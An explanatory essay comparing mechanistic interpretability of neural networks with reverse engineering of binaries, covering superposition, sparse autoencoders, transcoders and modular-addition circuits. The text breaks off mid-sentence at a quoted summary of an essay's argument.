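# Whether a perfect feature basis would make neural networks as tractable as binaries

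## What is being compared: a binary with a known instruction set and a network with known features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inner workings of trained neural networks to find out how they compute their outputs. A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula. Its designers choose the shape of the formula, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it by repeatedly adjusting them towards values that give better outputs. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of these numbers or more. Once training ends, no engineer can say what a given number is for.

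Interpretability researchers often compare their work to software reverse engineering. A reverse engineer starts from a binary, the compiled file of machine instructions and data that remains once the names and comments of the source code are gone, and works out what the program does. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped to treat language models the way a programmer treats a complicated binary, and to recover something like readable source code. The comparison has an obvious weak point, because processor makers publish the instruction set, the list of operations a chip can carry out and the exact effect of each. Researchers have no such list of features, the units in which a network represents things, and have to discover them.

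It is an open question how much a complete and correct list of a network's features would help someone trying to understand the network. The work might become ordinary reverse engineering, slow but doable, or finding the features might turn out to have been the easier half of the problem.

### How a transformer computes

Most of the argument concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that could come next. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as a code for the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the residual stream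 is a running sum of the layers' outputs so far. A last matrix converts the final sum into the scores.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each one has several heads working in parallel, and a head does two separable things: it computes how much one position should draw on each earlier position, and it copies a transformed piece of the earlier vectors across in those proportions. An MLP layer handles each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons. In small research models the function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function, the two matrices would be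 equivalent to a single matrix.

The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they are then the same for every input. The numbers the network computes at each point while processing a text are its activations, which differ from text to text.

Layers write to the residual stream by addition and read from it by matrix multiplication, so multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the direct effect of the earlier layer on the later one. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product virtual weights. They also point out that nothing in the design gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream a meaning. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that touches it, the network would behave identically. In practice the coordinates are somewhat special, which *Privileged bases in the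 transformer residual stream* provisionally traces to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Still, examining the residual stream one coordinate at a time is not a promising way to interpret it.

### Three features in two dimensions

The usual alternative is to look for directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property of the input, such as a word's gender or the presence of a curve in an image, that the network represents by a direction in that space. The activation vector is then the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction.

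One might expect a layer with two dimensions to have room for two features. It can hold more, at a price. Take three features that matter equally and are rarely present. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart:

- W₁ = (1, 0)
- W₂ = (−½, √3/2)
- W₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The next layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's arrow, then applying a ReLU. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when present. If only feature 1 is present, the vector is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the negatives to 0, leaving the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the vector is (½, √3/2) and the readings after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, so the right features come back at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and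 the information is lost. The scheme therefore works well as long as features seldom coincide, and most features in language seem to be rare.

This is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. It also explains why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, a nuisance researchers had noticed much earlier. In the triangle, the first coordinate changes whenever any of the three features appears, so someone who watched only that coordinate would see a unit with three unrelated meanings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed superposition in small artificial networks whose features they had chosen, and said they did not know how much of the geometry carries over to real models.

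In a real model, researchers have to find the arrows themselves, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for doing so. It is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, called the feature dictionary. Training penalizes it for using many entries at once. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, again using a few active entries. It computes z = ReLU(W_enc h + b) from the input h and then predicts the output as W_dec z + c. Training reduces both the prediction error and the size of z. These dictionaries are large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes transcoders with 163,840 entries for every layer.

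A sparse autoencoder lists the features present at one point in the computation, while a transcoder also supplies a readable substitute for a step. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains why such a substitute is useful. An experiment on a single sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames helped to switch on some later feature, but it can't show whether English surnames would have done the same. With transcoders, *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) writes the influence of feature i on a later feature j as the activation of i on this input times a fixed number, the dot product of i's output direction with j's input direction. This number is a virtual weight between the features and, like a line of code, stays the same for every input.

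### Olah's table

Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, drew the following correspondences between programs and neural networks in an informal note from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*.

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
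| Program state, memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

This table pairs features with variables and has no row for the instruction set, which would belong with the processor and therefore with the network's architecture. Researchers already know the architecture completely, so in the strict sense a network's instruction set has always been documented. It consists of multiplying matrices, adding vectors, applying a ReLU or a similar function, and normalising the attention proportions, which is far fewer operations than any commercial processor has.

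A reader who has a network's weights still does not know what its memory represents. Olah notes that a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, and a weight likewise means nothing until one knows what it connects. Reverse engineers of binaries have this problem too, because a binary has no variable names or, strictly speaking, variables. It has a stretch of memory, which the reader must divide into pieces that make sense separately before deciding what each piece stands for. Dividing a binary's memory is usually easy because most bytes hold one thing, partly for the convenience of programmers and partly because the hardware favours it. Superposition makes a network's memory harder to divide, which is why Olah thinks that finding the variables is arguably the central task.

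A complete list of features would therefore give a reader more than an instruction manual does. It would be like a symbol table, which maps each variable's name to its place in memory. Software vendors commonly strip out the symbol table before they ship a program, so most people who read binaries never get one.

A complete list of features also presupposes that there is a fact about what counts as a feature, and Olah admits that he has no satisfactory definition. If any function of the input counted, a detector for "car or cat" would belong on the list as much as a detector for cars, and the list would be endless. Counting only properties that people can name would rule out features that humans do not understand. He leans towards defining features as the "independent units" into which the representation divides, but grants that this is fuzzy.

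### What a manual gives the reader of a binary, and what it leaves out

An instruction set defines exactly what each instruction does. An addition instruction, for example, always adds two stored values, puts the sum in a specified place and sets a few status bits by a fixed rule. A patient reader who knows the starting state can work through any stretch of code with pencil and paper.

Only the instructions that the processor executes affect a program's run. A program may contain a million instructions and execute ten thousand of them to open a file, and a debugger (a tool that runs a program step by step) can record which ones. Someone studying that run can ignore the rest. In an ordinary transformer, by contrast, nearly every weight takes part in every computation, even if its contribution is tiny.

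Because instructions have exact meanings, the effects of editing them are also predictable. Malware often checks whether it is running under a debugger, and analysts have a standard way around this, which is to patch the check so that it always reports that there is no debugger. The analyst knows what the altered instruction will do before running it. The change may go on to affect other parts of the program, but the analyst could work out those effects step by step too.

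The instruction set manual doesn't give a program's names, data types or purposes. For example, it describes exactly how "call 40F880" transfers control to the code at that address, but the reader has to work out whether that code reads a file or encrypts one.

Knowing the instruction set also doesn't provide a general method for answering questions about a program's behaviour. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Suppose someone had a reliable test for "this program sometimes prints 7". Given any program P, they could build a new program that runs P silently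 and prints 7 when P finishes. Testing the new program would reveal whether P stops, but Turing proved that no test can do this for every program.

The theorem concerns all programs at once, so people can still prove things about particular programs, and they regularly do. It also assumes unlimited memory. A transformer that scores the next token runs for a fixed number of steps and accepts finitely many inputs, so in principle one could settle any question about a single pass by trying every input. This is impractical even for the very small model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them, making about 10 to the power 3,699 full-length inputs. For both binaries and networks, then, having exact rules for every step does not by itself answer the questions people most want to ask, such as whether the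 system ever does something harmful.

### How people read binaries

Even with a manual for the instruction set, reverse engineers mostly don't work by sitting down and reading the binary. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), presented at USENIX Security in 2020, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 practitioners with at least three years' experience. Each participant went back over a program they had reverse engineered while an interviewer asked why they did what they did. Three used an exercise binary because their normal work was confidential. All but one shared their screen. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, while the original jobs had taken between several hours and several weeks.

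Participants worked in three phases. They began with an overview, in which 15 of the 16 listed the file's text strings and its calls to the operating system and standard libraries to see which parts looked interesting. Then they scanned those parts for what the researchers call beacons, patterns that experienced analysts recognise. One participant noticed that an unpromising function filled a list with the values 0 to 51, concluded that it represented a deck of cards, and stopped reading the function. Finally, participants tested particular guesses with small experiments. Thirteen of the 16 ran the code under chosen conditions, and five altered the binary to force it down a particular path. They read line by line only when the code was simple or when running it would have been too much trouble, and the researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines that way.

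Ten participants looked things up in system documentation, including the meaning of machine instructions, and one complained that the more unusual instructions have hardly any good documentation. But participants spent most of their effort working out information that the documentation doesn't contain. Fourteen renamed variables as they went, and fourteen took notes.

Votipka and colleagues warn against generalising from their counts. Their participants were volunteers re-enacting work they had already finished, and may have made it seem more orderly than it was. *RE-mind* (2022), a larger project, recorded 16,325 minutes of work by 72 people, 39 of them novices, on two binaries they had not seen before. Later authors cite it for the finding that beginners typically go through code in sequence. The two studies are broadly consistent.

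The practitioners relied heavily on the fact that other people had written the program. Error messages, library calls, well-known constants and typical compiler output all reflect human conventions. One participant could tell when his decompiler (a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from a binary) had made a mistake, such as showing what looked like an infinite loop, because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd." This matters for the comparison with networks because neither an instruction set nor a list of features would guarantee such conventions.

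The standard of comparison is also changing, because language models have started to analyse binaries. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two small exercise binaries that 48 people had analysed in an earlier experiment. The models used the same commercial analysis program as the humans but could not execute the code. They wrote reports, which an automated grader marked out of seven. The researchers compared the models with the ten people per binary who had the best ratio of score to time.

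| | First binary: score | First binary: minutes | Second binary: score | Second binary: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 75.0 | 5.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 | 6.6 to 6.8 | 10.5 | 6.0 to 6.2 | 11.1 |

The other six models did much worse, and two of them scored nothing at all on the first binary.

One variation in the experiment comes close to testing how much a vocabulary helps. Models normally saw decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the source without the original names. The researchers replaced it with the real source code, which restored names, types and structure. Averaged over all nine models, scores rose by 0.80 of a point on the first binary and 0.58 on the second. The three strong models understood about as much as before but opened a smaller share of the functions, down from 89 to 65 per cent on the first binary and from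 73 to 33 per cent on the second. The evidence is limited, because these three models were already near the top of the scale and had little room to improve. Doria and colleagues also concede that the source code was public before some of the models finished training, so some of them may have seen it.

The same researchers decompiled 4,000 real programs and counted the tokens. The complete text of 1.9 per cent of Linux system files and 39.1 per cent of Windows applications was too long even for models that can take in a million tokens at once.

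### Four measures of tractability

Comparing the tractability of a network with that of a binary requires a testable definition of "tractable". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. This definition gives two measures of tractability, and the practice of reverse engineering suggests two more.

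1. Predicting behaviour on new inputs. The prediction has to come from the account of the mechanism, since anyone can find out what a network does on a given input by running it. With a binary the reader can trace the relevant path. Claims about all possible inputs are much harder, for the reason Rice gave.
2. Predicting the effect of an edit. The reader changes a part and says beforehand what will happen, including what will stay the same. Binaries do well here, and analysts patch them as a matter of routine.
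3. Completeness of the account. The participants in Votipka's study looked closely only at the parts of a program that seemed most likely to yield something useful. But what they skipped was merely unread. Any of it would have yielded to the same manual. A network may contain a remainder that is unexplained in a stronger sense, where the available units simply fail to reproduce what the network does.
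4. Cost as size grows. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer questions about snippets of under 150 lines. Large programs remain manageable because an analyst can leave most of the code alone. The question for networks is whether anything similar allows a reader to leave most of the features alone.

A system can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For example, an account of a network may reliably predict the effects of edits but cover only a small part of what the network does, or it may cover everything but be too long for anyone to use.

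### What "perfect" has to mean

A perfect dictionary here meets three conditions: it lists every feature in every layer, the weighted sum of its entries reproduces the activations with no error, and each entry has one meaning, which somebody has described correctly. No existing dictionary comes close to this. The definition also assumes that features are directions that add up, as in the triangle, but it doesn't cover how the features connect.

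The omission is deliberate, because people use the idea of a solved vocabulary in two senses. In the weak sense, it means having a list of the features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues use "solution to superposition" for any method that lets someone enumerate a model's features. The strong sense comes from the same paper's suggestion that a network in superposition may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, very sparse network that has the same features but a separate place for each. Recovering that larger network would provide both the features and a small number of clean connections.

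The triangle shows how much the two senses differ. Suppose the next layer only has to pick up each of the three features and pass it on, which takes three connections, one per feature. A reader who knows all three arrows exactly can multiply out the virtual weights and get a grid of nine numbers, with 1 along the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. The six −½ entries do nothing useful. They arise because three arrows share two dimensions, and improving the dictionary wouldn't remove them, since the dictionary is already perfect. In this small case the ReLU removes most of their effect, and the useful weights are easy to pick out. In a real network the grid has billions of entries. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* makes the general point that even "a perfect feature basis" would leave the virtual weights in superposition, and that some of them would be interference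 weights, which are useless or harmful to the network.

The list alone would not provide the safety guarantees that many researchers want from it, either. Elhage, Hume and colleagues observe that showing "there is no feature for deception" would be of limited use, because a capable model needs to represent deception to understand the world. A more useful claim would be that the features for deception play no part in certain circuits, which is a claim about connections. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the system into parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and checking the description. A perfect dictionary in the weak sense would complete the first step and part of the second, by identifying what each feature stands for. Researchers would still have to work out from the weights how the features interact.

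The question is open only if "perfect" is used in the weak sense, which does not require features to interact sparsely. A network with correctly named parts and few connections between them is already close to commented source code, so requiring sparse interactions would make the network tractable by definition.

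## The case that the missing vocabulary is the main obstacle

The argument that the missing vocabulary is the main obstacle starts from the number of possible inputs. A network that takes images or text has far more possible inputs than anyone could examine, and their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Olah, whose 2022 note makes the argument most directly, says researchers can get around this by studying toy networks with very few possible inputs, a network's behavior close to one chosen input, or only realistic inputs. The last approach once attracted him, but he came to think that even realistic inputs vary too much, since any object might enter a photograph from any side.

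Programmers can't test a binary on every possible input either, so they read its code. A twenty-line sorting routine determines the result for every possible list. A network's parameters are likewise a finite description of what it does on all inputs. A large model has many parameters, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often come to understand them eventually.

We should therefore read the parameters. But a parameter can only be understood once we know which activations it connects, and these form vectors with thousands of dimensions, so there are again too many possible states to survey. This is why Olah emphasizes finding the variables, which would let a reader split the activations into parts and think about one at a time.

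He allows one exception, for transformers that have only attention layers. Unlike most networks, these have mathematics simple enough for a researcher to describe each operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. The inputs and outputs are tokens, which people already understand, so nobody has to name anything in between.

Olah thinks that understanding a program depends more on meaningful variables than on modularity. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he says that one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". Many people think modularity matters more, because programmers find code much easier to follow when it is split into separate parts with limited contact between them. Olah agrees that modularity helps, but he doesn't think it is what makes understanding possible. He adds that interpretable features provide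 a kind of modularity, because a reader can then interpret each parameter separately, as a link between two features.

This is a good argument that the vocabulary is necessary, but a less convincing one that finding it is most of the work. Each parameter can be read as a link between two features when every feature has its own neuron. In superposition, a parameter connects neurons that each carry pieces of several features, so the reader has to calculate virtual weights instead. Olah remarks that a variable ultimately gets its meaning from the operations that use it, which makes it doubtful that anyone could finish the list of features before studying the operations. He also expects interpretability to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

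### A larger network behind the observed one

The connections might become readable too if, as Elhage and colleagues suggest in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network in superposition is noisily simulating a much larger and sparser one. Two mathematical results make such a simulation plausible. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Research on compressed sensing also shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero.

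Those results are about storing features, but a network also has to compute with them. To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 features with only 40 neurons. A ReLU network can compute an absolute value exactly with two neurons, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. The networks used each neuron for a single feature when the features were common. Once the features were rare enough, the networks used every neuron for several and produced useful approximations for more features than they had neurons.

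One of these tricks shows what "noisy" means here. A neuron takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and its output weights are the reciprocals, ½ for A and 2 for B. If A has the value 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which contributes a correct 1 to A's output but also 4 to B's output, where the answer should be 0. If instead B has the value −1, the activation is ½, which contributes a correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. Nearly all the interference therefore runs from A to B. A second neuron pushes B's output strongly downwards whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative number into 0. The pair works well as long as A and B rarely occur together.

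Elhage and colleagues point out that the larger sparse network was the "ground truth" in these experiments, because they had built the task out of sparse features. The definition of a feature they had in mind for the paper also relies on a larger network. It describes a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

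They expected a great deal from a "solution to superposition":

- With high probability, one could unfold the observed network's activations into those of the larger network.
- One could describe a vision model's activation for a dog's head as a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout.
- One could compare two activations without being misled by unrelated features whose directions happen to overlap.
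- One could check a claim against every feature in the model, which might expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for.
- One could understand the weights. Earlier researchers had traced circuits in vision models, but only where the weights connected neurons with a single meaning.

Elhage and colleagues describe a solution as "equivalent to (or necessary for)" these benefits. Having the features is enough to unfold the activations, but for understanding the weights, they argue only that a solution is necessary. We could know which neurons of the imaginary larger network are active without knowing how they are connected. The absolute-value experiment can't settle whether the features are enough to understand the weights, because its connections are as sparse as possible, with each output depending on one input. The paper lists as an open question whether useful computation in superposition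 requires a sparse structure.

### A network that adds numbers modulo 113

The best-known success for the vocabulary-first view is a small transformer that does modular addition. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A 12-hour clock does the same with 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out how it got its answers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

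The network had a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon memorised the training pairs but kept getting the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

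The network's code for the number 37 is a list of 128 numbers with no obvious meaning. Nanda and colleagues studied how the codes changed as the input ran from 0 to 112. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 available frequencies, six contributed appreciably to the codes, and only five contributed significantly in later parts of the network. Those five complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 inputs.

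Each frequency amounts to a way of arranging the numbers around a circle. For frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then sits at the angle wa, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). These sines and cosines were the missing vocabulary. Expressed in them, the algorithm is short:

1. The embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting code, turns a and b into their sines and cosines at the key frequencies.
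2. The attention and MLP layers combine these to get the position of a + b on each circle, in line with two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices work out cos(w(a+b−c)) for every candidate answer c and add up the results for the different frequencies.

The score for a candidate c is therefore approximately

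score(c) = α₁cos(w₁(a+b−c)) + … + α₅cos(w₅(a+b−c)),

where the α's are fixed positive weights. If c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. Taking all the weights as 1 for simplicity, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by one scores about −2. It takes several frequencies to do this reliably. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that was off by 8 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one short of a full turn. The other four frequencies bring that answer's total down to about 1.4.

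Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. They multiplied out the matrices between the neurons and the output scores and found that they could approximate the product with just ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The error was less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. When they measured the neurons' activations along these directions, the trigonometric functions of a + b that the algorithm calls for explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. The formula for the score explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores.

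For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variation. Most neurons therefore had a single role, so the better basis did not work mainly by separating polysemantic neurons. This lends some support to the claim that neurons already supply a usable vocabulary. But dozens of neurons shared each frequency, and an individual neuron's activations across a grid of input pairs looked only like ripples until somebody described them with sines and cosines.

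The researchers then altered parts of the network to see whether the effects matched their account. Loss measures error, so lower is better.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with the simple expressions | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the predicted functions of a + b in the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
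| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than uniform guessing (a loss of about 4.7), while removing nearly everything else improved its performance. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because we would have no particular reason to expect both results if the account merely described some pattern in the activations.

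Knowing the vocabulary also helped explain why the network suddenly improved on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the network relied on the key frequencies at each stage of training. They found that the circuit for adding numbers formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

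### How much depended on knowing the mathematics

Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Their network also accepted so few inputs that they could check all of them, which avoids the very problem Olah's argument starts from. And the task came with a ready-made theory. *A Toy Model of Universality*, a follow-up on related tasks, remarks that Fourier transforms are "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". (*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) trained the same type of network.)

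Multiplication modulo 113 shows that the wrong vocabulary can hide simple structure even in a task this small. Earlier researchers had applied the same Fourier transform to networks that multiply, found that all the frequencies seemed to be in use, and saw no simple structure. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. Nguyen sorted the inputs by exponent and applied the transform again. In the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order, and the input codes had four clear peaks.

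This is a workshop paper by one author, and its evidence is patterns in the weights and activations, without the ablations (deliberate removals) that made the addition result so persuasive. Still, it is the sort of result we would expect if the vocabulary-first view were right. A network that seemed to have no simple algorithm turned out to closely resemble the addition network once the reader chose different units. But Nguyen found those units by knowing some group theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model does. A perfect dictionary would remove this particular difficulty by providing the right units even if nobody could have guessed them.

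### The same circles with a different algorithm

But a perfect dictionary might not be enough to identify the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed to weight every position equally. Both usually placed the input numbers on circles, as Nanda's network had, but they then used different methods to add them. The standard transformer used Nanda's method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, and the other used what they call the Pizza algorithm.

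The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints fall on the line through 3 and 9. Each other total has its own line, so the network only needs to determine which line the midpoint is on. The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoints of 6 and 12 and of 3 and 9 are both at the centre of the clock, although the totals differ.

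In symbols, a single circle gives a candidate c the following scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. On the first circle, the Pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula 75.4 per cent.

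They also cut the input codes of both networks down to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4 per cent of sums right and the Clock network got all of them. Someone who had only a correct list of the input features, the circles, could not have predicted these differences. A perfect dictionary would do better because it also covers the later layers, where a reader would notice that the Pizza network's combined vector gets shorter as the inputs move apart. That would be a good clue that the algorithms differ, but the reader would still have to work out the algorithm from it.

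The circles are far from universal. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of their networks and the strength of attention. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task had input codes that met their strict test for circularity. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or along looping curves in three dimensions, and the researchers left most of the analysis of these networks to later work. The proportions reflect an unusual mixture of designs, so they don't measure how common circles are in standard transformers, but they do show that the well-known explanation covers only one group of solutions to a very simple problem.

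The Clock and the Pizza can be counted as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of detail. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out the same general procedure, which is related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10, because each remainder leaves several candidates and only 10 fits both. In the networks, the neurons at one frequency are active for a set of similar candidates that includes the right answer, and combining several frequencies narrows the choice down to one. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. This is a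 reasonable way to count algorithms, and it makes the networks look more orderly than Zhong and colleagues suggested, but it leaves out the difference that matters for predicting what happens when someone deletes a circle.

Their paper also describes a sharper disagreement about networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). *A Toy Model of Universality* explained these networks by extending the method of adding angles. Stander and colleagues later reverse engineered networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different kind of circuit. So competent researchers have reached incompatible accounts of what a network computes, even on small tasks with well-understood mathematics.

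### A step between known features

Nanda and colleagues had found the features that went into and came out of the addition network's MLP layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that this didn't explain how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked the corresponding layer in their Pizza networks by running it on every possible input. This confirms what the layer does but doesn't explain how, and it would be impossible in a network with many more inputs.

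Yip and colleagues found an explanation for the Pizza networks. The layer has to get from half the angle of a + b, which averaging produces, to the full angle. Each neuron receives a wave shifted by some angle φ, applies the ReLU, and passes the result on along another wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such neurons is a way of approximating an area by thin rectangles, as students do when they first learn integration, and the area in question is

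∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)),

with φ running from −π to π and k standing here for the frequency as an angle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, apart from the factor that depends on a − b. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The pattern held in another 150 networks, and it allowed the researchers to put a limit on the layer's error without trying every input.

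The features on both sides of this layer were known, yet almost two years passed before anyone published an account of how it worked. The delay alone proves little, since few people may have been trying. But the solution depended on treating a sum over neurons as an integral, an idea that was nowhere in the list of features. This is probably the most awkward result for the view that the missing vocabulary is nearly all of the problem. It also gives that view some support, because the step had a compact explanation, and Yip and colleagues could hardly have looked for it without knowing what went in and what came out.

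### Five hurdles after superposition

By 2024 Olah had revised his ranking of the problems. In "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he recalls that a year earlier he would have ranked superposition first, scale second (getting from understandable pieces of a model to an understanding of the whole), and superposition in attention layers a distant third. Sparse autoencoders had since brought a lot of progress on the first problem, and he listed five remaining hurdles, only some of which a perfect dictionary would remove.

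| Hurdle | What it involves | Would a perfect dictionary remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Dictionaries omit many features, especially rare ones | Yes, by definition |
| Cross-layer superposition | Several layers share the work of representing one feature | Mostly |
| Attention superposition | Several heads share one task, and one head has a part in several tasks | In part |
| Interference weights | Some virtual weights exist only because features share dimensions | No |
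| "Zooming out" | Many small facts about features have to add up to an account of the whole model | No |

The two middle cases depend on what the dictionary covers. If several layers build up a feature, a complete list for each layer would include it, correctly labelled, wherever it appeared. A reader could then match the entries but would still need to work out how much each layer contributed. In an attention layer, the dictionary would identify the information that the heads read and wrote. It would not explain why a head drew on one earlier word and ignored another, because that depends on how features at two positions match up, which a list of the features at each position does not show.

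Olah was optimistic about all five hurdles. He thought researchers had plausible ways to make progress on many of them soon, partly because so few people had tried, and could work on them in parallel. Superposition in its basic form, by contrast, had often made it hard even to investigate later problems. This is a more modest claim for the vocabulary than the one in his 2022 note. On this view, the missing features were the first obstacle and held up work on the rest, but were not necessarily the largest. He placed a "final challenge" beyond the five hurdles, which was to actually understand the network.

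## The claim that individual neurons already supply the vocabulary

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks that neural networks mostly already have the vocabulary others consider missing. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", a 26,000-word essay published on 15 October 2026, he argued that a network's own neurons are its readable units and that researchers had misread the evidence against this. He had helped produce that evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he co-wrote the 2020 research that presented neurons as the building blocks of vision models, and three years later he started OpenAI's effort to explain neurons automatically, whose tools could label only a tiny share of them.

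Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay at length, including a summary of the argument in four steps:

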